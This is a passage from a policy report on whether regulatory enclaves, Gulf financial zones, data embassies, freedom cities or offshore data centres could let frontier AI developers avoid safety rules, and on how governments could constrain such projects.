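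DIFC is also one of the few zones with binding rules written specifically for AI, and these add to companies' duties. Regulation 10, which DIFC added to its data protection rules in 2023, covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" that process personal data. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) traces its concepts to OECD guidelines and to British and European data law. Companies must tell users when such a system is handling their data, design it to be fair, transparent and secure, and limit it to purposes that people have defined. Some high-risk uses require certification and an *Autonomous Systems Officer*, a member of staff who is responsible for the system.

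Regulation 10 concerns privacy, but it could affect a frontier developer. Developers train large language models on huge collections of web pages, which are full of names, biographies and other personal details. A company in DIFC that trained on such data would have to consider whether it was processing personal data as the regulation defines it. It would face no limit on model size and no test for whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

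Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) describes the centre's proposal, open for consultation until 18 July 2026, to add "safety" to the principles in Regulation 10. Developers would have to assess the risk of harm, including physical harm from robots and other devices. A new Regulation 11 would let the centre recognise outside certificates, so a company that already holds a respected one might not need another. Hadef & Partners consider the changes a refinement rather than a new system of control.

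These plans are part of a larger campaign. In April 2026 DIFC announced that it would become the first "AI-Native" financial centre, with robots for some maintenance and security work, and legal frameworks that cover AI agents. Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to become the world’s first AI Native financial centre* predicts 25,000 jobs and $3.5 billion in economic benefits, and lists light "legacy" regulation among the centre's advantages. But most of the programme is about banks and other financial firms that use AI, and these firms care a great deal about whether foreign regulators trust the place where they are registered.

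ADGM has said less about AI, and its statements are also about finance. In 2021 its financial regulator joined Dubai's and two federal bodies in a consultation on guidelines for financial firms that adopt AI and other new technologies. ADGM's *The World Alliance Releases 2026 Report on Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2026) announces a survey of 12 financial centres and stresses the need for responsible governance. This material can help a bank decide how to supervise a credit-scoring model, but it does not cover how to train a frontier model.

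### Astana and Gelephu

Kazakhstan's Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) resembles Dubai's in most respects, but Kazakh law applies to whatever the centre's own acts don't cover, while UAE federal civil and commercial law doesn't apply in Dubai's centre at all. Kazakhstan passed a general law on AI in November 2025, which might apply to a developer in the AIFC on any subject the centre's own rules don't cover.

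Bhutan's Gelephu Mindfulness City is closer to a charter city. King Jigme Khesar Namgyel Wangchuck announced it in December 2023 as a special administrative region of more than 1,000 square kilometres on the Indian border, with power to make its own laws. Its first law, in 2024, adopted 18 statutes from Singapore and ten sets of financial regulations from ADGM. This resembles Romer's plan but lacks a guarantor, because Singapore has taken on no duty to uphold the statutes.

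Gelephu can write its own laws, which makes it one of the more plausible places for a future exemption, and Bhutan has hydropower to sell. So far the city has used that power mainly to reassure investors with familiar business law. The city depends on the Bhutanese monarchy, which created it and could change its terms.

### Data embassies

A *data embassy* is a data centre in one country that operates, by agreement, under the law of another. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia runs most of its government online and had suffered large cyberattacks ten years earlier. It keeps copies of essential records, such as its land and population registers, in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working if an invader or hacker disabled the systems at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server room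 without Estonia's permission.

Saudi Arabia wants to turn this arrangement into a business. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) calls "revolutionary". It would create three types of hub:

- In a *private hub*, a foreign government runs a data centre for itself, much as Estonia does. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes these as "operated solely by a Guest Country".
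- In an *extended hub*, a company runs the data centre under an agreement with the foreign government whose law will apply.
- In a *virtual hub*, a provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities have approved.

Despite its name, Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law contains no rules on AI. It is meant to persuade foreigners that their data would be as safe in the kingdom as at home. For example, a French hospital could store patient records in a virtual hub under French law, and a French judge could still order their disclosure. Another motive was access to chips restricted by American export controls, which analysts cited by Computer Weekly thought the law might help the kingdom obtain.

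This would usually not suit a developer trying to escape its own government. If Reef Labs were an American company and put its servers in a hub under American law, it would pay to move to Saudi Arabia and still be subject to American rules. A hub could shelter it only if a third country with weak AI rules agreed to let its law apply there, and the Saudi authorities accepted that country. Two governments would then know about the project and share responsibility for it.

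The question remains hypothetical. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide from an international law firm, lists the draft as not enacted, and there is no sign that it has been enacted since. The guide also notes that Saudi Arabia has only non-binding guidelines on AI and no AI-specific law, so even developers outside a special zone have no AI statute to be exempted from.

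### Freedom cities

The campaign for enclaves has had high-level political support in the United States, where Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to build new "freedom cities" on federal land. A lobby group, the Freedom Cities Coalition, took up the idea and met White House officials after Trump returned to office. One of its members is Trey Goff, the chief of staff of Próspera, whose developers by then had good reason to want a more dependable host country.

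In *Unregulated tech tests*, an article for the German technology site heise, Weiß describes cities that supporters hope to build, where companies could try out medicines without the usual approval, run nuclear reactors with less supervision and skip environmental reviews for new factories. Oman and Johor offer no such exemptions from substantive rules. Supporters say these rules reduce employment and slow innovation. Weiß replies that their campaign ignores the people regulation protects, and that the cities' owners would hold the power in them.

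AI is a minor theme in Weiß's article. Weiß suggests that AI companies might benefit from free use of data, but does not say the coalition plans this. The headline names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a supporter. As evidence, Weiß cites Altman's investment in Minicircle, the gene-therapy company in Próspera, and his involvement in Oklo, a nuclear company that would gain from lighter rules. These ties may show a financial interest in such cities, but not a plan to train models in one.

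The coalition has proposed three legal routes. The president could issue an executive order for certain areas. This would be quick but weak, because an order cannot override an act of Congress and the next president can cancel it. Congress could approve a permanent agreement that creates special tax and regulatory zones. Or Congress could create *federal enclaves* with their own comprehensive legal frameworks, and the coalition expects these enclaves to have the strongest powers.

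A federal enclave could matter for AI safety because several of the first American rules on frontier models came from states. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. On a military base where the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction, most state laws passed after the government took over the land do not apply. A freedom city with the same status might exempt a developer from state rules about what it did on the site. California could still argue that its law covered a model sold to Californians, and the developer would have to follow any federal rules that Congress had not waived.

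Supporters worked on draft legislation for freedom cities in 2025, and Goff expected a result by the end of that year. No freedom cities bill appears to have reached Congress since. The closest is a housing bill with a similar name, described in the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty Introduces “Freedom to Build Act” to Make Housing Affordable Again* (2026). It would encourage deregulation so that builders can put up more homes, but it would not create a city with its own laws.

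### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made its own proposal for zones late in the Biden administration. PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for ‘Digital Enterprise Zones’ May Supercharge US AI Development* describes government-backed "AI economic zones" in which states and the federal government would speed up permits for data centres, chip plants and power systems, and give AI companies tax incentives. OpenAI also called for a law to help build power lines and fibre-optic networks, and for using the US Navy's experience with nuclear reactors.

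This is good evidence of what a frontier developer wants from a zone, because OpenAI could have asked for anything. It asked for the same sort of help a car maker might want with a new factory. A few months later, in March 2025, OpenAI did seek relief from substantive rules, but it wanted that relief nationwide. It urged the White House to protect developers from a patchwork of state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. An American company with offices, staff and customers in many states gains little from an exemption that applies at only one site.

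### Waivers without a zone

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would attach exemptions to a company's product, not to a place. Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, explain that an AI developer could ask the White House's science office to waive or modify federal regulations while the developer tested a product or offered it temporarily. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

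The case for such waivers is that agencies wrote many regulations before anyone imagined software doing the job. A rule might require a human inspector to look at each part of an aircraft engine, even if a camera and a model found more cracks. A supervised trial would show whether the old rule still protected anyone. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* promises the bill would allow such trials while "preserving accountability". The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would let companies treat safety as optional. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, places the bill in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI.

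A waiver would have been more useful to the maker of an AI medical device than to a company training a frontier model. When Cruz introduced the bill, federal agencies had detailed regulations for medical devices but none requiring developers to test general-purpose models for safety before releasing them. The bill has also made little progress. Congress Docket's tracking page, *SANDBOX Act* (2025), shows no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day Cruz introduced it.

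Some states already have similar schemes. Utah passed a law in 2024 that lets its AI office reduce penalties for a company while the company tests a product. One of the first agreements was with ElizaChat, a mental-health app for teenagers. Texas created a sandbox that allows tests of up to 36 months. These schemes cover particular products and officials follow the trials, so they would not suit a developer that wanted to avoid attention.

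### Has a frontier developer used a zone to avoid a safety rule?

No AI company is publicly known to have used a zone to avoid a safety rule. Nobody could yet have trained a model in a freedom city, in a Saudi data embassy under the draft law, or in an Omani zone where construction has not begun. Companies do operate in Johor, DIFC and ADGM, but there is no published exemption from an AI safety rule in those zones.

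Frontier developers have gone to the Gulf for other reasons, such as power, land and capital. OpenAI is a partner in a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced together in May 2025. The campus needed American export licences for its chips, so OpenAI probably didn't join the project to escape American oversight.

This record is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. Binding rules on frontier models are recent and few are expensive to follow, so developers have had little reason to relocate. If a large state banned training above a certain size, an exemption would become valuable, and a place with its own legislative power could grant one quickly. DIFC held only a short public consultation on its 2026 changes, and it could loosen a rule by the same procedure. But DIFC and ADGM get their income from banks that need the trust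 of regulators in London and New York, and one notorious AI tenant could cost them more than it paid in rent.

A developer looking for weak AI rules may not need a special zone. Próspera's founders wanted one because Honduran law already covered most of what they hoped to do differently, from company registration to medicine. But many countries still have no binding law on frontier models. In those countries, a developer can rent a site outside any zone, and a zone would add only lower taxes, better courts or a promise that the rules won't change.

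## Could an enclave host a frontier AI project?

A few zones connected to large power grids, mainly in the Gulf, could host a frontier AI project if they got the chips. Próspera could not host one with the electricity now available on Roatán, and as of December 2026 no data centre at sea is close to the size required. Almost any enclave could host smaller activities, such as modifying an open-weight model.

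### How much electricity would it need?

Electricity is the easiest need to calculate:

facility power = number of chips × power per chip with its server × overhead

An overhead of 1.2 means that for every 100 watts the computers use, cooling and electrical losses use another 20. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) including its share of the server. A data centre with 100,000 of them therefore needs 100,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.2, or about 168 megawatts (MW).

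The world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites. The record has since doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would reach about 1.45 million H100s by December 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected a similar figure, 1.4 million, for Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Tennessee.

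Newer chips do more work per watt. An Nvidia Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kW, including its share of the server, but does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Reaching 1.4 million H100-equivalents would take 560,000 Blackwell chips, and 560,000 × 2 kW × 1.2 comes to about 1,340 MW.

Estimates for real sites are similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle in Indiana first, with about 1,037 MW for its computers alone. Amazon built it for Anthropic. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. Epoch AI assumes that an Amazon site draws 1.2 times as much power as its computers, so New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW in all. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figures about 80 per cent of the time.

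One training run doesn't need a whole site of that size, because developers also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch's data to estimate that the largest run up to August 2026 drew over 100 MW. So 168 MW is a reasonable low estimate of the power a frontier project needs, and a developer that wanted to match the leaders would need more than 1,000 MW.

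Some developers have managed with far less power. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, which would need only about 3.4 MW. But that figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments DeepSeek used to work out its methods. The largest models are also much larger now.

### Roatán and Abu Dhabi

Roatán's electricity company has 28 MW of propane engines, 12 MW of solar panels and a 3.9 MW wind farm, according to Wärtsilä, the Finnish company that made the engines. Together they can supply about 44 MW on a sunny, windy day, and the island's peak demand has to fit roughly within that. Construction Links' *Bergen Engines and Sampol collaborate to power 25MW power plant* reports an order for another 25 MW. Even with the new plant, the 168 MW data centre would need 2.4 times the island's total capacity, and New Carlisle would need 18 times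 that capacity.

Reef Labs, the hypothetical AI company on Roatán, planned to build its own power plant. According to Wärtsilä's *Roatan*, four 7 MW engines greatly improved the island's unreliable power supply in 2017. Reef Labs would need 24 of the same engines, with none in reserve. At 45 per cent efficiency, they would burn about 700 tonnes of propane a day, all of which would have to arrive by ship.

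A richer island would have trouble too. Caribbean Focus puts Grand Cayman's record peak demand at 129.8 MW, so a 168 MW data centre would more than double it. The island's utility already warns of widespread blackouts by 2027. The data centres planned for Satuyé would at least be on the Honduran mainland, but the whole country's peak demand is only about 2,000 MW.

By contrast, the Abu Dhabi campus that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025 is meant to reach 5,000 MW. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1,000 MW of that, starting with 200 MW in 2026. The first 200 MW alone would be enough to power the 100,000 H100s.

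The campus lies outside Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial centre with its own civil law. A developer could register a company in the financial centre and run its computers on the campus, but federal law would apply to the computers. Johor is broadly similar, with plentiful land and power but under Malaysian law. Places with enough electricity for frontier AI rarely have the most legal independence.

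### Chips, money and people

No enclave makes advanced AI chips, so a project would have to import all of them. A few companies design the best ones and depend heavily on one manufacturer in Taiwan. A buyer in a small zone may need an American export licence and competes with the largest technology companies, which order years ahead.

Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI's database in May 2026 listed the New Carlisle data center at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 million per megawatt. The total is nearly as much as the Honduran economy produces in a year. At the same price per megawatt, a 168-megawatt site would cost about $5.3 billion. The $275 million that the developer of Oman's AI zone hopes to attract would pay for less than 9 megawatts, and the roughly $100 million raised by Próspera's parent company would pay for about 3.

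The enclave wouldn't have to raise this money itself, because a rich developer could bring it. But few companies or governments can spend $5 billion on one site, and most of those few have offices, customers and bank accounts in large countries.

*Network links* to the outside world are unlikely to be a major obstacle to training. If the training data came to 100 terabytes of text, an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second could carry it in about nine days, or a ship could bring it on disks. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and could leave over the same connection in less than five hours. The links inside the data centre are more demanding, because chips training one model constantly exchange results at speeds that a satellite connection cannot match. The chips therefore have to be close together or joined by dedicated fibre.

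Staff are also less tied to the site than they used to be. Building a large data centre takes thousands of workers for a year or two, and afterwards it needs technicians and guards. The researchers can work from another country, though they remain subject to its law. If they moved to the enclave, they would need homes, schools and permission to work. Honduras's zone law and Oman's employment rules both restrict the hiring of foreigners.

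### What is running at sea?

No large floating data centre operates today, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026). The main projects on or under the water are small or unfinished, and nearly all are close to shore.

| Project | Power | Whose waters? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-gang, Shanghai, underwater | 24 MW planned, 2.3 MW in the first phase | China | Operating |
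| Stockton, California, river barge | About 6.5 MW | United States | Opened in 2021, later put up for sale |
| Denv-R, France, floating | 0.1 MW | France | Launched in 2023 |
| NetworkOcean, San Francisco Bay, floating | 0.02 MW | United States | Trial |
| Keppel, Singapore, floating | 25 MW | Singapore | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| Samsung and Mousterian, Texas, river | 100 MW | United States | No tenant or final contract, due in 2028 |
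| Mitsui OSK Lines, converted ship | 20 to 73 MW | The state whose port it uses | Planned for 2027 |
| Panthalassa's Ocean 3, drifting | 0.03 MW | Far offshore, so mainly its flag state | About to go to sea |

The Shanghai underwater data centre is an example of an offshore site that works. Engineers lowered a cylindrical cabin of servers onto piles in the seabed, next to an offshore wind farm that powers it. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) says it officially began operating in May, about 10 kilometres from the coast. At that distance, it is well within China's territorial sea. The site also belongs to a special zone. Lin-gang Special Area's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026) lists state-owned China Telecom among the data centre's users and says that some of the servers there help to develop Chinese language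 models.

Even at its full 24 MW, the underwater data center in Shanghai would have only a seventh of the power that 100,000 H100s need. Only its 2.3 MW first phase was running in February, and the total investment was reported as 1.6 billion yuan, or about $228 million (Zhang, 2026, *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*).

The sea's main advantage is cheap cooling, but this matters less for the best AI data centres than for ordinary ones. The Shanghai project is supposed to use 22.8 per cent less electricity than a centre on land. Its total electricity use is about 1.15 times that of its computers alone, so if both centres run the same computers, the ratio for the one on land is about 1.5. A modern Amazon site has a ratio of 1.2, and compared with that the saving is only about 4 per cent. For 100,000 H100s, that would reduce the power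 needed from 168 MW to 161 MW.

Most of the other projects also depend on land. Nautilus's data centre barge in Stockton uses river water for cooling but has its offices and loading area on the bank, according to *Nautilus puts Stockton floating barge data center up for sale* in the trade publication DCD. Its owner wanted $45 million. Keppel's project in Singapore has a large cloud company as a customer, according to w.media's *Singapore's floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026). India Seatrade News (2026) reports that China has an underwater data centre off Hainan, and that Mitsui will convert a 120-metre car carrier into a data centre with a sister company of Karpowership, which rents out floating power stations.

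Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has the most ambitious design. It would build two 50 MW units in Korea and moor them on a river in Texas, where they would use power from the local grid. Samsung chose an inland river partly to avoid hurricanes, which would also threaten a floating data center in the open Caribbean. In August the American Bureau of Shipping, which checks the safety of ship designs, approved a 200 MW version in principle, according to Giella (2026), in *Texas may get world's largest floating data center*. A hull big enough for 100,000 H100s is therefore plausible. But Cho Jin-kyun, a Korean engineering professor quoted by Voltgrid News, points out that power and communication lines still have to come from land.

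The project is also subject to Texas politics. Just after a state moratorium on environmental permits for data centres expired, Samsung said it expected the order. Giella quotes the campaign group Public Citizen, which objects that the developer has not even named the river.

### Could a data centre at sea make its own power?

Panthalassa, the company backed by Peter Thiel, wants to put data centers on steel vessels that would drift hundreds of miles from shore. Waves would lift seawater into a reservoir on each vessel, and the water would run back down through a turbine to power the chips on board. Satellites would carry the results. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) reports that the company has raised more than $300 million this year and has opened a factory in Washington state.

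Each vessel produces very little power. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* puts the output of the 52-metre Ocean 3 at about 30 kilowatts, enough for 21 H100s, and that of Ocean 4, which the company plans to sell from 2027, at about 200 kilowatts. Running 100,000 H100s would take 700 of the larger vessels even if all their power went to the chips. Hundreds of drifting vessels cannot exchange data fast enough by satellite to train a frontier model. Answering users' questions is more feasible because each vessel can work alone, and for that use an investor may be right in telling the Wall Street Journal that the only limit is how big a factory the company can build.

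Other designs are at an earlier stage. Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, tested a wave machine for 13 months and generated about 10 kilowatts, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). It now wants 500 kilowatts from each unit and a gigawatt in total within five years. In San Francisco Bay, the start-up NetworkOcean has run a single H100 on 20 kilowatts of floating solar panels (ServerNews, a Russian technology site, 2026).

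A large floating project could burn fuel instead. Ships already carry power stations of more than 100 MW, but they normally sit in a harbour next to a gas supply. On the high seas, tankers would have to refuel the station every few days in all weathers. Samsung is considering small nuclear reactors for the long term, but a reactor at sea would need a government willing to license it and take responsibility for it.

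### The barge that never existed

In 2023 a company called Del Complex announced the *BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster*, a fleet of barges in international waters where developers could train AI. Each barge would carry more than 10,000 H100 GPUs, run on solar power and have its own armed force. DCD's *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* quotes the company's promise that work on board would be "free from regulatory oversight".

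Del Complex was an art project, but some people took it seriously. In *The first AI nation*, TechRadar valued each barge's chips at $500 million and wondered whether such ships could become sovereign AI states. Vice investigated and noticed that the company called itself an "alternate reality corporation". Samuel (2023) pointed to that investigation in *And wearing another hat*, a reply on a mailing list for supercomputer engineers. Techopedia found that the pictures were altered photographs of the *Estrella del Mar III*, a floating power plant in the Dominican Republic.

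Applying the formula would have raised doubts straight away, because a barge with 10,000 H100s would need 16.8 MW day and night. Solar panels at sea might average 40 watts per square metre over 24 hours, so the barge would need about 420,000 square metres of them, nearly 60 football pitches, plus batteries for the night. The programmer John Carmack was among those who questioned the power and the cost at the time.

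The number of chips was more believable. In 2023, 10,000 H100s could have trained a model of GPT-4's size in about two months. By late 2026 the same chips would provide less than 1 per cent of the largest site's computing power. The power plant in the photographs can produce about 145 MW, enough to power most of a real frontier site, but it burns gas and is moored in a river in the middle of Santo Domingo.

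### Which AI activities could an enclave host?

Training a frontier model is the hardest AI activity to host. The table compares it with three others.

| Activity | What it needs | Roatán | A zone on a large grid | A platform at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Over 100 MW and billions of dollars | No | Yes, if it can get the chips | Not yet |
| Serving a model to users | From one server to hundreds of megawatts | A small service | Yes | A small service |
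| Modifying an open-weight model | Often less than 1 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a high price |
| Registering a company whose computers are elsewhere | A registry and a legal system | Yes, though Honduran courts reject the zone's authority | Yes | Only through a state on land |

*Serving a model* means running it to answer users' requests, and a company can start small. Each answer needs only a few chips, and text uses so little bandwidth that a satellite link would be enough. The Stockton barge could hold about 4,600 H100s, enough for a real business. A company needs more chips as it gains customers, and especially if they use AI agents, which may work for hours on a one-sentence request. A service with hundreds of millions of users needs sites like New Carlisle. It also needs a way to take payment in the countries where its users live, which was one of HavenCo's problems.

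*Modifying an open-weight model* means training it a little further, for example to make it better at chemistry or change which requests it refuses. Another developer has already paid for most of the training. A small team might use 64 H100s. These would need about 108 kilowatts with overhead, roughly as much as a mid-sized hotel, which Roatán could supply today.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, so a team that builds on one starts not far behind the leaders and does not have to build a large data centre.

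A modified model may outperform the original at a particular task, but a small team is unlikely to pass the leading developers in general ability. That would take much more training and nearly as much electricity as a frontier project. Closed models could also pull further ahead if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so.

An enclave adds little to this work. The same 64 chips would fit in an office building in almost any city, and few countries restrict what people do with a downloaded model. A small team would have little reason to move unless many more countries imposed such restrictions.

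*Registering a company* is easier still. An AI developer could become an e-resident of Próspera while its computers stayed in Texas and its researchers in London. Registration could change the company's taxes, its shareholders' rights and the law that governs some of its contracts. It would not exempt the data centre from American law or the researchers from British law, so the developer would still have to obey any limit on training in force where the training happened.

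The worrying case for frontier AI policy is therefore a large state that offers a developer both gigawatts of electricity and an exemption from safety rules. The Gulf states have the electricity but have not published such an exemption. Próspera, whose legal system imposed few duties on AI developers, is on an island without enough electricity.

### How long would the host have to keep its promise?

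Próspera's investors wanted legal stability for 50 years because a city takes decades to build and pay for. If a host has a 5 per cent chance each year of reversing its promise, the promise has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving three years but only an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50, so the city's investors would probably lose.

Three years might be enough for an AI project. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and a training run takes a few months more. The developer can then transfer the trained model elsewhere in a few hours over an ordinary internet connection. A city needs longer, because its streets, schools and homes cannot be moved when the law changes.

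A host whose laws seem too unstable for a city may therefore still be stable enough for one training run. Próspera had more than four years between its first approval and the repeal of the zone law, and it was still operating four years after that. But its history suggests that a 5 per cent annual risk of a broken promise is optimistic for some hosts. At 20 per cent a year, a promise has only about an even chance of surviving three years. The risk also rises around elections, as the founders in Honduras and Tahiti learned.

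The main argument on the other side is the size of the investment in a data centre. If a developer puts $5.3 billion into a site and would lose all of it in a reversal, a 14 per cent chance of reversal within three years is an expected loss of about $760 million. A bank that lends for 15 years would care about the whole period, and with a 5 per cent risk of reversal each year, the promise has only a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long. A developer could rent the site instead, but the landlord would charge for taking on the risk.

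The owner might not lose everything. Chips make up much of the cost, and the owner could ship them out if the host allowed it. On land, the owner would still have to abandon the building, the power lines and the substations. A floating data centre could be towed away, which is Patri Friedman's old argument for building on water, but it would then need another mooring with 100 MW or more to spare, and few harbours have one.

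Competition also makes three years less adequate than it looks. If the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow almost elevenfold in the two years it takes to build one. A developer that started in December 2026 with a plan to match New Carlisle would be far behind the leaders when its site opened. More efficient training methods would help, but the leaders would use them too. To stay at the frontier, the developer would have to keep expanding in the same place, and its investors would have to decide at each expansion whether they still trusted the host.

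## How can host states, neighbours and other governments constrain an enclave?

A frontier AI project would probably have to stay in one place for two or three years, so governments that object would have time to act. The host state controls the land and the law that applies there, and neighbours may control the enclave's supplies. Governments further away control most of the advanced chips, the largest markets and the banks that handle international payments.

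| Who acts | What they can use | What it can stop | How an enclave might cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Repeal, police, criminal law, licences, the grid, customs | Almost anything on the site | Stability agreements, investor claims, a share of the profits for the host |
| Neighbours | Electricity, fuel, cables, ports, airspace | Supplies and travel | Generators, satellite links, other routes |
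| Home states | Criminal law, tax and travel rules for their nationals | The work of staff, managers and investors | Staff from other countries |
| States that control chip technology | Export licences | New chips and replacements | Stockpiles, smuggling, rented computing elsewhere |
| States with large markets and banks | Sanctions, conditions on sales | Income, payments and loans | A sponsor who wants the model, not the revenue |

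### The host state

The host state has the most options. It can repeal the enclave's law, refuse visas to its researchers, hold its chips at customs or send in the police. Honduras took legal measures against Próspera but did not send in the police, and the zone is still open. A large data centre would be easier to stop than a zone full of small companies, because it depends on one large power supply. If the host's grid provides the 168 MW that 100,000 H100s need, an engineer at a substation can end a training run in minutes. Reef Labs, the hypothetical company on Roatán, would have its own power plant, but Honduran officials could stop the propane tankers from docking.

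The host may not want to constrain the enclave. Suppose a government with an annual budget of $2 billion earns $100 million a year from a data centre. If it closed the site, it would have to replace 5 per cent of its budget to prevent a danger that mostly threatens other countries. Ministers may also fear a legal claim from the investors, as Honduras had reason to fear.

A host can limit such claims by negotiating exceptions before it signs an agreement. CAFTA-DR, the treaty behind the Próspera case, lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, lets its members stop tobacco companies from using investor arbitration against anti-smoking rules. A legal stability agreement with an AI developer could make a similar exception for rules on dangerous models. The developer's bank might accept this exception more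 readily than a general power to change the law, because tax, property and contract law would stay fixed.

### Thailand and the scam compounds

Some hosts do not control their territory. Shwe Kokko, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, began in 2017 as a privately built "new city". Its developer, the Chinese-born businessman She Zhijiang, worked with a militia that controlled the land. Myanmar's elected government began investigating the project in 2020, but the army overthrew that government the following year. Shwe Kokko and nearby compounds such as KK Park became centres of online fraud, where gangs forced trafficked workers to cheat people around the world.

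Much of the area's electricity came from Thailand. When Thailand cut power to Shwe Kokko in 2023, the compounds there switched to diesel generators. Pressure for stronger action grew in January 2025, after traffickers lured a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, to Thailand and took him across the border. On 5 February Thailand cut off electricity at five points along the border, about 20 MW in all, as well as internet connections and fuel exports. Within weeks, militias that had protected the compounds released about 7,000 people.

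The fraud continued, with the compounds running on generators and smuggled fuel and using Starlink satellite terminals in place of their Thai internet connections. Ordinary residents of the border towns also lost power. In October 2025 the news agency AFP published satellite pictures of new buildings going up. That month Myanmar's army raided KK Park, and SpaceX, which owns Starlink, disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. Thai police arrested She Zhijiang in 2022 after he travelled to Bangkok, and Thailand extradited him to China in November 2025.

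A fraud centre can carry on like this because it needs to power little more than phones, laptops and lights. A frontier data centre could not, because diesel generators producing 168 MW would burn about a million litres of fuel a day. That would fill some 34 large tanker lorries, which no smuggler could hide. But a team using 64 H100s to modify an open-weight model would need only about 650 litres a day, which a pickup truck could carry.

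Wealth also makes a blockade easier to survive. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt closed their airspace and ports to Qatar, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border. Qatar flew in food from Turkey, used Iranian airspace and kept exporting gas by sea. The four states lifted the blockade in January 2021 without getting what they had demanded. A zone with a rich Gulf host could probably hold out for as long as an AI project needs, but a private settlement on a small island probably could not.

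### Britain's law against pirate radio

Britain closed most of its offshore radio stations without boarding them, by making it a crime to help them. Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop music in March 1964 from a ship outside British waters, and others soon followed. In 1965 members of the Council of Europe agreed that each state would punish its own nationals, and people on its territory, for helping such stations. Britain's Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act took effect in August 1967. A British subject who worked on a station, brought it food or fuel, or bought advertising on it could go to prison for up to two years.

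Most of the stations closed by the day the law took effect. Roy Bates had planned to broadcast from the platform he soon declared to be Sealand, but never did. Radio Caroline moved its office to Amsterdam and stayed on the air until March 1968, when the Dutch company that supplied its two ships towed them away over unpaid bills. The BBC made the law easier to accept by launching its own pop station, Radio 1, in September 1967 and hiring many of the pirates' presenters.

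The success was incomplete, as Radio Caroline returned in the 1970s with supplies from countries that had not yet banned such help. It was still broadcasting in August 1989, when Dutch and British officials boarded its ship and removed equipment. By then governments had also changed the law of the sea. Article 109 of the 1982 convention lets a state arrest people who make unauthorised broadcasts from the high seas if it can receive the signal. States could agree on a similar exception for AI, though the one for radio took almost two decades.

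The British law worked mainly because the stations depended on British advertising. An AI company that sold subscriptions in Britain would be just as vulnerable. A developer funded by one wealthy sponsor who wanted the model for himself would have no customers to lose and would need only supplies and staff.

### Nationals, customers and banks

The cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, started in 2014, tried to serve Americans from a place with weak rules. Its founders registered its parent company in the Seychelles, and prosecutors alleged that one of them, Arthur Hayes, had joked that it cost just "a coconut" to bribe officials there. US law required an exchange with American customers to check who they were and to watch for money laundering, but BitMEX let people trade with little more than an email address.

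In October 2020 the US government charged Hayes, his two co-founders and an early employee. Police arrested one of the founders in Massachusetts, and Hayes flew to Hawaii the following April to surrender. The exchange finished checking its customers' identities within months of the charges and paid $100 million in a civil settlement in 2021. All four men pleaded guilty in 2022. None went to prison, though Hayes spent six months in home detention. The exchange pleaded guilty too, and in January 2025 a judge fined it another $100 million. That March President Trump pardoned the four men and the exchange.

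The United States did not need the Seychelles to cooperate, because the founders and many of their customers were within reach of American law. But the charges came almost six years after BitMEX launched, and an AI developer could train and release several models in that time. The pardons did not reverse the changes BitMEX had made, but they give future founders a reason to think a friendly president may cancel their punishment.

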